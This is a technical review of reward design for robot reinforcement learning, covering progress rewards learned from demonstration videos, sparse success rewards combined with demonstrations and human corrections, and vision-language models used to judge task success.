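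Recorded data can also make these predictions wrong when the demonstrator has information the agent lacks. Suppose an operator can feel when a memory module is aligned and presses hard only then. In the recordings, success nearly always follows a hard press, so a model trained on them may predict success for pressing hard on a misaligned module. To address this problem, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train on cautious estimates of what each action would have led to. This substantially raised success rates on tasks with this kind of hidden information. An agent that collects its own data has less of this problem, because it chooses its actions from the same observations that the model receives.

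## Learning progress from demonstration videos

A video of someone doing a task shows the earlier states in order as well as the final state that a photograph of the finished task would show. For example, when someone puts a cup into a closed drawer, the open, empty drawer appears later in the video than the closed one, so a model that learns the order of the frames can give the open drawer a higher score.

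The output of such a model can serve as a *progress reward*, which rises as the agent gets further along the sequence in the video. The videos do not need to record motor commands, so people can film their own hands. The main assumption is that the demonstrator makes steady progress, so a later frame is always closer to success. This assumption fails when the demonstrator hesitates, picks up the wrong object or undoes a step.

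### Counting back from the last frame

Edwards and Isbell turn each video into training targets for a value function. They assume a reward of 1 at the last frame and 0 at every other frame, and then count back from the end. In a video of T frames, numbered from 0 to T − 1, frame t gets the label

V(sₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹

The exponent is the number of steps left. The table works this out for a video of five frames with γ = 0.9.

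| Frame | Scene | Goal classifier's label | Progress label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drawer closed | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Hand on the handle | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Drawer open | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Cup above the drawer | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Cup in the drawer | 1 | 1 |

A network learns to predict these labels from single frames. In the corridor with a bend, a video of someone walking to the goal gives the same values that a model of future success would learn from an agent that already walks there. However, the video gives these values before the agent has ever reached the goal.

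The labels depend on the demonstrator's speed. If a second person takes ten frames to put the cup away, the closed drawer gets the label 0.39 in that video, and a network trained on both videos learns the average, 0.52.

One of the two ways Edwards and Isbell use the learned values is in Q-learning. Ordinarily, the agent relies on its own estimate of the next state's value, which is useless until the agent has succeeded once. They replace that estimate with the value learned from the videos, so an action that leads to the open drawer gets a target of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 the first time the agent tries it.

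Alternatively, Edwards and Isbell use the values for potential-based shaping, with a reward of γV(s′) − V(s). With the labels in the table, every step along the demonstrated route earns exactly 0, waiting at frame 2 earns −0.08, and going back from frame 2 to frame 1 earns −0.15. The agent therefore learns from small penalties for waiting and going back. Edwards and Isbell suggest shaping when the values are wrong for some states, because an agent that maximises a faulty value function directly can get stuck.

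After training on only ten videos of people pouring a liquid, the model predicted values that rose as the glass filled in a new video. In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, both methods learned significantly faster than ordinary reinforcement learning with the game's sparse reward, averaged over five runs on levels that were not in the training data. The CoinRun training videos were 1,000 episodes played by an expert agent. The comparison does not count the 2.5 million steps used to train that agent.

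This experiment shows that ordered recordings can speed up learning compared with an exact success signal. It doesn't test Edwards and Isbell's claim about goal classifiers, because none of its agents learned from one.

### Learning which of two frames comes later

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, ask less of the model. Instead of predicting how many steps are left, it only has to judge which of two frames from the same video comes later. The network gives each frame a score u(s), and the probability that frame i comes after frame j is

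exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ))

If the open drawer scores 3 and the hand on the handle scores 1, the model gives an 88% probability that the open drawer comes later. The video supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. Slow and fast videos give the same answers for the same pair of scenes, which removes much of the dependence on speed.

To turn the score into a reward, Yang and colleagues set the score of the starting state to 0 and compute the probability that a state comes later than the start:

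p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

The ranking model is trained only on successful videos, so its scores for states outside those videos are unreliable. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with 20 demonstrations in a maze with two walls. The model gave high scores to areas the demonstrator never entered, and an agent that always moved towards higher scores might not have reached the goal.

They therefore add a discriminator D. Its positives are all frames of the videos, not just the last ones, and its negatives are the agent's own observations. The full reward is

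r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

where α sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises the agent for visiting states that the demonstrator did not visit.

The discriminator can keep the agent near the demonstrated route, where the ranking is reliable, and the ranking gives the direction of travel, which the discriminator doesn't. The two terms may be hard to balance. If the start has a score of 0, log p(s) is −0.69 there and can never exceed 0, so the ranking adds at most 0.69 between start and finish, whereas a discriminator whose output goes from 0.01 to 0.99 adds 9.2 when α is 1.

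Yang and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, using camera images. For comparison, they trained the arm with a discriminator on the same videos but without the ranking term.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | Discriminator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance to goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance to goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
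| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping objects off a table | Objects left | 0% | 60% |

The discriminator also failed on a sixth task, drawing. Both methods had the same data, so the comparison isolates the value of knowing the order of the frames. The comparison does not involve a goal classifier, and it has only one figure per task, with no measure of the spread between runs. For scale, VICE-RAQ took 6,200 steps to learn to push a mug. The tasks and robots differ, but goal images and a few answers from a person can evidently be enough to learn a task in about as many steps.

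In simulation, Yang and colleagues did compare Rank2Reward with a goal classifier, VICE, and with other methods. They used eight tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs per method. Rank2Reward clearly did best on four tasks, including using a hammer and opening a drawer. It matched the best alternative on two tasks and did worse than it on the other two.

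### Learning distance from unrelated videos

Both methods so far need videos of the task itself. *Value-implicit pre-training*, which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) proposed in *VIP*, learns from videos of people doing other things. It trains a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists reflects how many steps separate the images. If d(o) is the distance from frame o to the last frame and o′ is the frame after o, training pushes the distances towards

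d(o) = 1 + γ · d(o′)

With γ = 0.9, the distance should be 1 at one step before the end, 1.9 at two steps and 2.71 at three. For a new task, the user supplies only a goal image, and the reward for each step is the decrease in distance to that image.

Ma and colleagues trained the network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions. With the distance reward, reinforcement learning succeeded in 40% of cases. With the true success signal as the reward and the same network processing the images, it solved none of the tasks. Giving the agent the true positions of the objects instead of images did not help.

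This comparison helps judge goal classifiers because a perfect classifier with a 0/1 reward would give the same signal as the success reward that failed. It also weakens Edwards and Isbell's expectation that a better-shaped reward requires more demonstration data, since the user supplied only one picture per task. The additional data came from the large video collection, which a network can reuse for many tasks.

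A small video collection cannot replace a large one for training the network. When Ma and colleagues trained it on only about 20 demonstrations of each real-robot task, the resulting policies failed every trial, and a safety mechanism nearly always stopped the arm. When they trained it on Ego4D instead, policies learned from the same demonstrations succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the task.

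The training objective also has a mathematical flaw. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that the loss in the published code has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as all the distances are scaled up together. In practice, they often found that the learned distances were roughly right up to a constant factor, but nothing guarantees this.

### The right arm pose without the object

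Progress rewards typically fail because the model judges progress by the robot's arm instead of the object it is moving. In every successful video of a robot lifting a block, the arm ends up raised with the block in its gripper. The arm also fills more of the picture than the block, and the model can use it alone to tell how late in the video a frame comes. No training video shows the arm raised without the block, so the data doesn't correct this.

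In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (2024), Biza, Weng and colleagues describe a model trained only on the timing of frames. It gave a high value to an image in which the arm matched the goal image but the block was still on the table. They note that agents tend to find such states because they are easier to reach than the real goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues found the same problem in a window-opening task. The arm imitated the opening movement in mid-air without touching the handle, and both VIP and Rank2Reward scored this as progress.

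A model that always receives frames in their original order can also learn to ignore their content and output steadily rising scores for any video, including one of a robot doing nothing. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the first frame in place and shuffling the rest. The reward is then the correlation between the order the model assigns to the agent's recent frames and the order in which they occurred.

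Some tasks break the assumption of steady progress. Liu, Wen and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts an object inside and withdraws. The hand passes through the same position four steps before the end and one step before the end, so a model that receives single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 remaining steps, for both. Giving the model several recent frames could help it distinguish the two visits.

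### Pushing down false goals

Biza and colleagues combine the timing loss from VIP with a correction for false goals. Let S be the similarity of two images after the network has processed them, from −1 to 1. The loss is

L = L_VIP − ω₁S(g, g′) + ω₂S(g, g_neg)

Here g and g′ are goal images from two successful videos, and g_neg comes from the final frames of one of the agent's failed episodes. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are both 1 in the experiments. The second term pulls real goals together, and the third pushes the agent's false goals away from them. The timing loss then extends this correction to the frames that lead up to a false goal.

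The reward for a step from s to s′ is

R(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ = (S + 1)/2 measures similarity to the goal image on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is a separate reward for success. Suppose Φ is 0.4 at the start and 0.9 when the arm is raised with an empty gripper. The agent earns 0.5 for raising the empty gripper. Once training has pushed the value of that state down to 0.4, the movement earns nothing.

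Rewarding the change in Φ also limits the harm an error does before it is corrected. Raising and lowering the empty gripper gives a reward of 0.5 and then −0.5, whereas using Φ itself as the reward would give 0.9 for every step the gripper stayed up. Biza and colleagues tried that version, and it did about as well on two easy tasks but considerably worse on two hard ones.

The progress reward guides the search, but a goal detector still determines whether the task is finished. The method needs R to identify which episodes failed, and on real robots vision models supplied R. For a kettle task, for example, a large pre-trained model classified the kettle as open or not open.

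Using only failures as negatives avoids a problem that VICE shares with some progress rewards. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict how far a frame lies between the start and the goal. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly push its estimates for the agent's frames towards 90% of their current value. This greatly helped on hard tasks such as opening a door, but on a simple reaching task the agent soon succeeded and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to penalise correct behaviour. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) adds that lowering the score of everything the agent visits discourages exploration, even of states on a shorter route to the goal.

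*TimeRewarder* gets negative examples from successful videos. Its model receives two frames, u and v, from a video of T frames and predicts (v − u)/(T − 1), which is negative if v comes first. A video of a drawer opening therefore also provides examples of moving away from the goal when its frames are paired in reverse order. When Liu, Wen and colleagues removed the reversed pairs, performance fell sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp an object.

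### Tests against goal classifiers

The most informative experiments give a goal classifier and a progress reward the same videos. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) did this, and one of the rewards it compared came from a goal classifier trained on the videos' last frames. Its own method learns which frames correspond across videos. It takes a frame from one video, finds the closest match in a second, and then finds that match's closest frame in the first. The network is trained to return to the frame where it started. The reward is then the negative squared distance to the average last frame.

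The task was a simulated two-dimensional sweeping game in which agents of different shapes push three objects into a zone. A long stick needed about 48 steps on average and a small gripper about 111, so a method that relied on step counts would have worked poorly. Zakka and colleagues report that their reward clearly outperformed the alternatives, and that in some cases agents learned in fewer steps than with the true sparse reward.

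Biza and colleagues tested their reward against VICE, Rank2Reward, the true success signal and other methods on four simulated tasks, with four runs each. The robot arm has to pick up a cube in Pick cube and Lift, move a can in Can, and put one block on another in Stack. They used 100 videos for Stack and 20 for each of the other tasks. With their reward, the agent learned the first three tasks in every run and Stack in one of four runs. With VICE, Rank2Reward or the success signal alone, it generally learned only Lift.

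VICE had beaten a sparse reward in earlier studies but did no better than one here, which supports the worry that goal-classifier rewards are hard to learn from. But VIP's timing loss alone also solved only Lift, even when training continued on the agent's data. The order of the frames was therefore not enough, and the correction for false goals accounted for much of the improvement.

Pick cube and Lift involve the same action, but the cube appears smaller in the images for Pick cube. Biza and colleagues suggest that the other methods ignored the small cube and learned to recognise the arm's movement. If so, a closer camera or cropped images might have helped them as much as a different reward.

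Rank2Reward's poor result is surprising after its success on Meta-World and a real arm. Biza and colleagues tried it with four versions of the image network and reported the best result. On Meta-World, Ayalew and colleagues found that *PROGRESSOR* did better than Rank2Reward on most of six tasks, and Liu, Wen and colleagues found that *TimeRewarder* did better than both on most of ten. In each of these studies, the winning method was the researchers' own. They knew how to tune it and chose the tasks, so the advantage reported in any single study is probably too large.

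*TimeRewarder* also did better than Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine of the ten tasks, using 100 videos per task and only 200,000 environment steps. The researchers attribute this to the hand-written reward giving little guidance before the arm touches the object. A reward learned from video can therefore outperform one that an engineer wrote with full knowledge of the state.

### When demonstrations can replace a dense reward

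If the demonstrations include the robot's actions as well as video, the agent can also store them alongside its own experience and learn from both. Biza and colleagues did this with a method called RLPD, with and without their progress reward. The next table gives the average return over four runs. Each step in which the task is finished adds 1 to the return, so the return is roughly the number of steps spent in the goal state.

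| Task | Demonstrations | Success reward only | With progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick cube | 1 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Pick cube | 5 | 54.6 | 53.4 |
| Lift | 1 | 28.2 | 306.8 |
| Lift | 5 | 271.7 | 287.1 |
| Can | 20 | 0 | 89.3 |
| Can | 100 | 0 | 91.2 |
| Stack | 20 | 0 | 107.6 |
| Stack | 100 | 0 | 100.1 |

Both columns use the same demonstrations and learning algorithm, so the difference comes from the reward. On Pick cube, five demonstrations made the progress reward unnecessary because the agent could copy enough of the task to reach the goal and then learn from the success signal. On Can and Stack, 20 demonstrations were enough with the progress reward, but without it the agent did not reach its first success often enough to learn, even with 100.

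Biza and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of these tasks, which fits the earlier calculations of search time in the two corridors. Even with the progress reward, training to fit a square nut over a peg succeeded in two of four runs with 110 demonstrations, and the agent only occasionally reached the goal on a coffee-machine task.

### Demonstration effort against robot time

Edwards and Isbell expected that people could save robot time by giving the agent more experience. Results from three real-robot tasks (opening a drawer, lifting a soft toy and opening a kettle) support this. Biza and colleagues' reward led to success within one to two hours, while the success signal alone did not. The size of the saving is unknown, because a run that never succeeds gives only a lower limit on the number of steps required.

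The human effort required is also hard to measure, because many of the demonstrations took the researchers little work. A program that could already do the task produced the Meta-World videos for *TimeRewarder* and the robot's own drawer-opening demonstrations for Biza and colleagues. Someone with a new task has no such program. If recording a demonstration and resetting the scene takes two minutes, 20 demonstrations take 40 minutes. That would be worthwhile if it saved several hours of robot practice, but not for a task that the robot can learn from photographs in 90 minutes.

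Training on a robot also takes human work. When Biza and colleagues' tabletop arm practised, a person reset the scene by hand, so each extra hour of training also required someone's attention. Saving steps matters less on a robot that can reset its own task.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the recording work:

- Biza and colleagues added 100 videos of people opening a drawer to five of the robot doing it, and the robot learned much better than with the five alone.
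- Liu, Wen and colleagues combined a single simulated demonstration with 20 videos of people on each of three tasks. Success was low with either source alone and substantially higher with both.
- Levy, Saini and Shrivastava (2024), in *WayEx*, used one demonstration without actions. Each demonstrated state gets a value according to the steps that remain, and the agent receives that value when it comes close enough. Training took about half as long as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the method needs the positions of objects instead of images.
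- Large video-language models such as *SOLE-R1* (2026) estimate progress from a written goal and the robot's camera images.

A video can also restrict the agent more than a photograph does. Rank2Reward penalises states that the demonstrator did not visit, which discourages a robot from taking a shorter route. Biza and colleagues' reward seems less restrictive. In separate runs, their robot learned to open the drawer by gripping the handle, gripping the top edge, hooking a finger through the handle and gripping from below. When it learned from demonstrated actions instead, it always gripped the handle, as in the demonstrations.

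## Keeping a success-only reward and shortening the search

A progress reward helps an agent by scoring some failures higher than others. An engineer can instead leave every failure at 0 and help the agent succeed early through demonstrations, corrections or a favourable starting position. The agent then has a success to learn from, and the goal classifier only has to confirm that the task is finished.

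### How an early success shortens training

A demonstration that records actions as well as images can go into the agent's replay buffer, and the algorithm learns from it as if the agent had acted. In the corridor where every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, random search takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach a goal 20 moves away. One demonstration adds 20 steps to the buffer, the last with a reward of 1. If the algorithm updates them from last to first, the estimated value of the starting position rises above zero after 20 updates, before the agent has moved.

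The demonstration is enough in this corridor because a mistake leads back to a position on the demonstrated route. A robot that misses a socket by 2 millimetres may instead jam its plug against the rim, in a position that no demonstration includes.

As the agent practises, steps from its own failed attempts soon outnumber the demonstrated steps. RLPD, the method that Biza and colleagues combined with their progress reward, compensates by drawing half of every training batch from the demonstrations. Suppose there are 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each and the agent has taken 30,000 steps of its own. The demonstrations make up 6% of the data but 50% of each batch, so a batch of 256 steps contains about one demonstrated success, even if the agent has never succeeded.

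Starting the agent closer to the goal also shortens the search. If it starts five moves from the end of the same corridor, and mistakes send it back only to that starting point, random search takes 62 steps on average.

A small workspace rules out most of the places where a robot could waste time. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a robot holding a plug move only within a box of 6 by 6 by 17 centimetres and turn by about half a degree either way. A cube with sides of 50 centimetres has about 200 times the volume. The engineer has to know roughly where the goal is to set the box's limits, but a goal classifier doesn't need that information.

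Another option is to start with a policy trained to imitate people well enough that it sometimes succeeds. Raising the starting success rate from 0.1% to 20% makes the wait for the first success about 200 times shorter.

### Results with twenty demonstrations

*SERL* combines RLPD with small starting areas, 10 to 30 centimetres across. For each task, a person steered the arm through 20 demonstrations. The robot then learned to insert a connector into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes. Moving an object between two bins took 105 minutes, because the robot learned a second policy that brought the object back. The policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task. Policies that only imitated 100 demonstrations succeeded about 10%, 20% and 59% of the time on the three tasks, respectively.

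These results support the value of demonstrations more than they support a strictly sparse classifier reward. The circuit-board task used a reward based on the arm's position. The other two used a classifier, but *SERL* gives log p as its reward formula, which may rise as the robot gets closer to the goal. Researchers at the University of Washington later used the software on their own robot. Again with 20 demonstrations, it learned in 19 minutes to insert a peg and succeeded in 100 of 100 trials.

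*SERL* also lists results from earlier systems on similar insertion tasks. Systems with a shaped reward and no demonstrations took between 40 minutes and 3 hours, where they reported a time, while those with a success-only reward and 25 to 30 demonstrations took 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The robots and tolerances differ too much to rank the two approaches. But *SERL* was several times faster than other systems with the same kind of reward, so implementation details probably matter as much as the reward does.

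### Correcting the robot while it practises

HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL by Luo and colleagues, adds a person who watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The procedure is:

1. Choose cameras that show whether the task is finished, and crop their images to the relevant area.
2. Train the classifier on about 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, check it on separate images, and collect more examples of any kind it gets wrong.
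3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. Start reinforcement learning, and take control when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from.

For one task, in which the robot knocks a block out of a tower with a whip, a person rather than a classifier judged every attempt.

The program stores each correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the agent's own steps. It stores the agent's actions before and after the correction only with the agent's own steps. Corrections therefore get the same extra weight as demonstrations, and they start from the states where the agent goes wrong.

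Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the learned values too high and can make training unstable. They corrected the robot often at first and less as it improved, until it needed no help. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) similarly found that correcting every minor mistake made the policy too dependent on a person.

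The next table shows how much training six of the tasks required. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each. The last column gives the success rate of a policy that learned by imitation from the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections.

| Task | Environment steps | Training time | Imitation with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 32,000 | 1.5 hours | 29% |
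| Fitting a solid-state drive | 21,000 | 1 hour | 79% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 50,000 | 2.5 hours | 26% |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 18,000 | 1 hour | 35% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 36,000 | 2 hours | 41% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 108,000 | 6 hours | 2% |

The times include resets, pauses and computation. At ten steps per second, the 32,000 steps for the memory module account for only 53 of the 90 minutes.

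Luo and colleagues also trained versions without corrections on three tasks, with these success rates:

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping the object, a quick movement that is hard to correct partway through. On the dashboard task, 200 demonstrations were not enough, but 20 demonstrations with corrections led to success in every trial. Corrections therefore help because of where they are given, not just because they add human data.

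The failures without any human guidance support Edwards and Isbell's worry that learning only from recognizing the goal may take many steps, although a score of 0% does not show how many. Easier tasks may need much less help, since VICE-RAQ learned to push a mug onto a coaster without a demonstration. The results also support the trade-off Edwards and Isbell expected between human guidance and robot time. But the guidance did not have to be part of the reward, because learning from a sparse classifier reward took little robot time when combined with demonstrations and corrections.

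### What the person's time costs

Preparing a task for HIL-SERL takes little work. Labelling the images takes about five minutes, and recording 20 to 30 demonstrations of about ten seconds each takes another three to five minutes, not counting resets. Most of the work is supervision, because someone has to watch the robot for as long as it trains.

*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that a person controlled roughly 15% to 20% of steps early in training and 0% to 3% near the end. If the average were 10% on the memory module task, the person would steer for about five minutes but have to stay attentive for 90.

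Corrections also vary in quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to steer robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a method that copied every correction would often copy a worse action. Reinforcement learning can use the results to determine which corrections to follow.

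Liu, Yu and colleagues replaced the person's corrections with rules based on one demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, a planner moves it back. If the gripper gets stuck near the target, it retreats and replays part of the demonstration. The rules switch off after the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

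On six tasks, including inserting plugs and opening a drawer, this method took 8 to 45 minutes to reach 50 successes in 50 trials. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes and was faster on only one task. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time as the new method, succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four. SERL might have succeeded with more time, since the comparison stopped when the new method was ready. The new method still needed a person to label successes, and nobody varied the starting arrangement in this comparison. However, it learned to insert a plug faster than the demonstration did, in 54 steps instead of 99.

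Another way to save labour is to train a model that detects unproductive behaviour and guides the robot back to a promising state. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

### Why choose a plain success signal

Luo and colleagues prefer a sparse reward because a shaped one takes time to design for each task and is sometimes infeasible. A 0/1 reward also gives the agent fewer ways to earn reward without completing the task. A robot earns nothing for raising an empty gripper or stopping beside the socket, so training does not reinforce either behavior.

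The agent can still exploit false positives, which receive the same reward as real successes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* points out that a classifier with 95% precision before training can make many errors once the robot starts to practise. The paper's remedy is to retrain the classifier whenever a person corrects a false positive or false negative.

A 0/1 reward can also match what the engineer wants to measure. If each episode ends with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average undiscounted return is the success rate. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses such a reward, with the stated objective of maximising the success rate. With a dense reward, a policy can improve its return by earning more reward in failed episodes, without succeeding more often.

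Discounting weakens the match between a policy's expected return and its success rate. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 on several tasks, which makes a success after 50 steps worth about 0.22 and one after 100 steps about 0.05. This encourages speed, and their robots finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation with corrections. But a policy that takes 50 steps and succeeds half the time would score about 0.11, more than twice as much as one that takes 100 steps and always succeeds.

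Without discounting, a plain success label cannot distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so it gives little guidance once the robot usually succeeds (*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, 2026). The paper's method therefore learns separate estimates of whether an attempt will succeed and how efficiently it is going. On three two-armed tasks, it raised success rates from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%.

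A dense reward may still be the better choice where progress is easy to measure. *BEE* (2026) uses a 0/1 reward for plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a snack and placing a bowl on a plate. For aligning a cloth with a target area, it rewards each improvement in alignment. A vision program measures how much the cloth and the target overlap, and this measurement is also used to determine success.

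### Pre-trained policies and long tasks

Success-only rewards become harder to use as tasks get longer. Demonstrations alone were not enough for assembling the dashboard, or for moving a can or stacking blocks in Biza and colleagues' simulations. Luo and colleagues are unsure whether HIL-SERL would work on much longer tasks. To assemble a whole shelf, they trained a separate policy for each of three panels and used scripted movements in between. The combined system succeeded in all ten trials, compared with one in ten for imitation with corrections.

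More recent work often starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has already learned many tasks by imitation, so it may first succeed at a related task within a few attempts. *ConRFT* (2025) found that starting from such a model took less training time on the robot and fewer corrections than training from scratch.

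*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of each task to a pre-trained model and uses reinforcement learning only for the hardest part. For example, the model picks up an Ethernet cable and brings it to the port, and a small trainable network then adjusts the model's suggested movements to insert it. The hard part lasts 5 to 20 seconds in a task of 30 to 120 seconds. A person decides when the hard part begins and gives a reward of 1 if the robot succeeds.

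The robot practised each of four tasks 400 to 1,000 times, producing 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. Those times exclude resets and other delays; on the Ethernet task, five minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. People also recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task beforehand, far more than for HIL-SERL. The robot's success rate at driving in a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On easier tasks, where the model was already reliable, the robot became up to three times as fast at the hard part.

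HIL-SERL did not learn the Ethernet task in the same laboratory, even with 20 demonstrations and corrections. The robot had no box to limit its movements, and it took 50 actions per second instead of 10. A 20-second phase therefore has 1,000 steps, and a success at the end has to affect the values of all of them. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues reduced this to 100 decisions by having the policy choose ten actions at a time. A version that chose single actions could not reliably match the starting model, but it also used a weaker image network, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason.

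Success labels can also improve a whole vision-language-action model on tasks that last several minutes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained one to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the program computes the reward from that label:

rₜ = 0 at the end of a success, −C at the end of a failure, and −1 at every other step

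where C is a large constant. The value of a state on a successful attempt is then minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns to predict these values, first from the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations used in pre-training and then from the robot's own attempts. The program marks each action as good or bad according to how much it improves the predicted outcome. The model trains on all the actions together with these marks, and is then asked for good ones. The label is binary, but the value network turns it into feedback on individual actions, much as a progress reward would.

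For folding T-shirts and shorts, the researchers ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections. The success rate was already high and rose above 90% in the first round, and after both rounds the robots folded 50% more items per hour. Box assembly needed 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections. After two rounds, the robots completed twice as many boxes per hour. If every attempt had taken the full ten minutes allowed in testing, one round would have used 160 hours of robot time.

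Reinforcement learning from success labels can also remove a specific fault. In a test where the shirt's collar had to end up facing upwards, the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues still relied on people to label attempts, reset the scene and, on some tasks, correct mistakes. Their robots tried only random variations on what the policy already did, unless a person stepped in. The researchers consider this reasonable when the starting policy already takes sensible actions. Such limited exploration would not work for a new task at which that policy never succeeds, unless a person demonstrated the task or corrected the robot.

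## Using pre-trained vision-language models to judge success and progress

In most of the methods so far, a person or a classifier trained on pictures of the task judges success. A *vision-language model*, a large network trained on images and text that can answer written questions about pictures, could do this instead. The engineer describes the task in a sentence, such as "put the mug on the coaster", and uses the model's answer as the reward. Whether this reward is sparse depends on the question the engineer asks.

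### From a yes/no question to a progress score

The simplest question to ask a vision-language model is whether the last image shows the finished task. The answer gives the same 0/1 reward as a goal classifier with a threshold. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) among the early examples. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to classify whether a task was complete, and later projects used such answers as rewards.

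The reward can also reflect the model's uncertainty. TOPReward, a method from 2026, prompts the model to judge whether a video shows the task completed and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. This is the log p reward with a pre-trained model in place of the classifier, so it can vary before the first success.

Another option is to measure how well the image matches the description. One network turns the image into a list of numbers x, another turns the description into a list y, and the reward is their cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). The reward changes with every image, but training the networks to match images with captions does not ensure that it rises steadily through a task. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that the scores of vision-language models in general need not be smooth over time or have a consistent scale, so they suit coarse judgements better than dense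 rewards.

A pre-trained vision-language model can also take a video and estimate how much of the task is done. Unlike a progress reward trained for one task, it can do this for any task the engineer can describe.

| Output used as the reward | Can distinguish one failure from another | Can distinguish steps within a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the last image | No | No |
| Log-probability of "true" at each step | Yes | Yes |
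| Similarity to the description at each step | Yes | Yes |
| Progress score at the end of the attempt | Yes | No |
| Progress score at each step | Yes | Yes |

### Teaching a general model what failure looks like

Large collections of robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, with few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They trained two models on about 45,000 videos, including these examples and real evaluation runs, to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete).

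They then tested 22 models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Apart from RoboReward, these models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

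*Robometer* trains a model on over a million videos, including many real failures. Progress is hard to measure at each moment of a failed attempt, so the model also learns to judge which of two videos shows the task done better. Some comparisons use successful videos with a section played backwards, which look like a robot undoing its work.

The researchers tested several models on 976 new videos from three institutions, using two measures that run from −1 to 1. The first is the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in successful videos. The second measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The models included GVL, which prompts GPT-5 mini to estimate progress from shuffled frames, and ReWiND, a smaller network that learns from demonstrations and rewound videos.

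| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward (larger model) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
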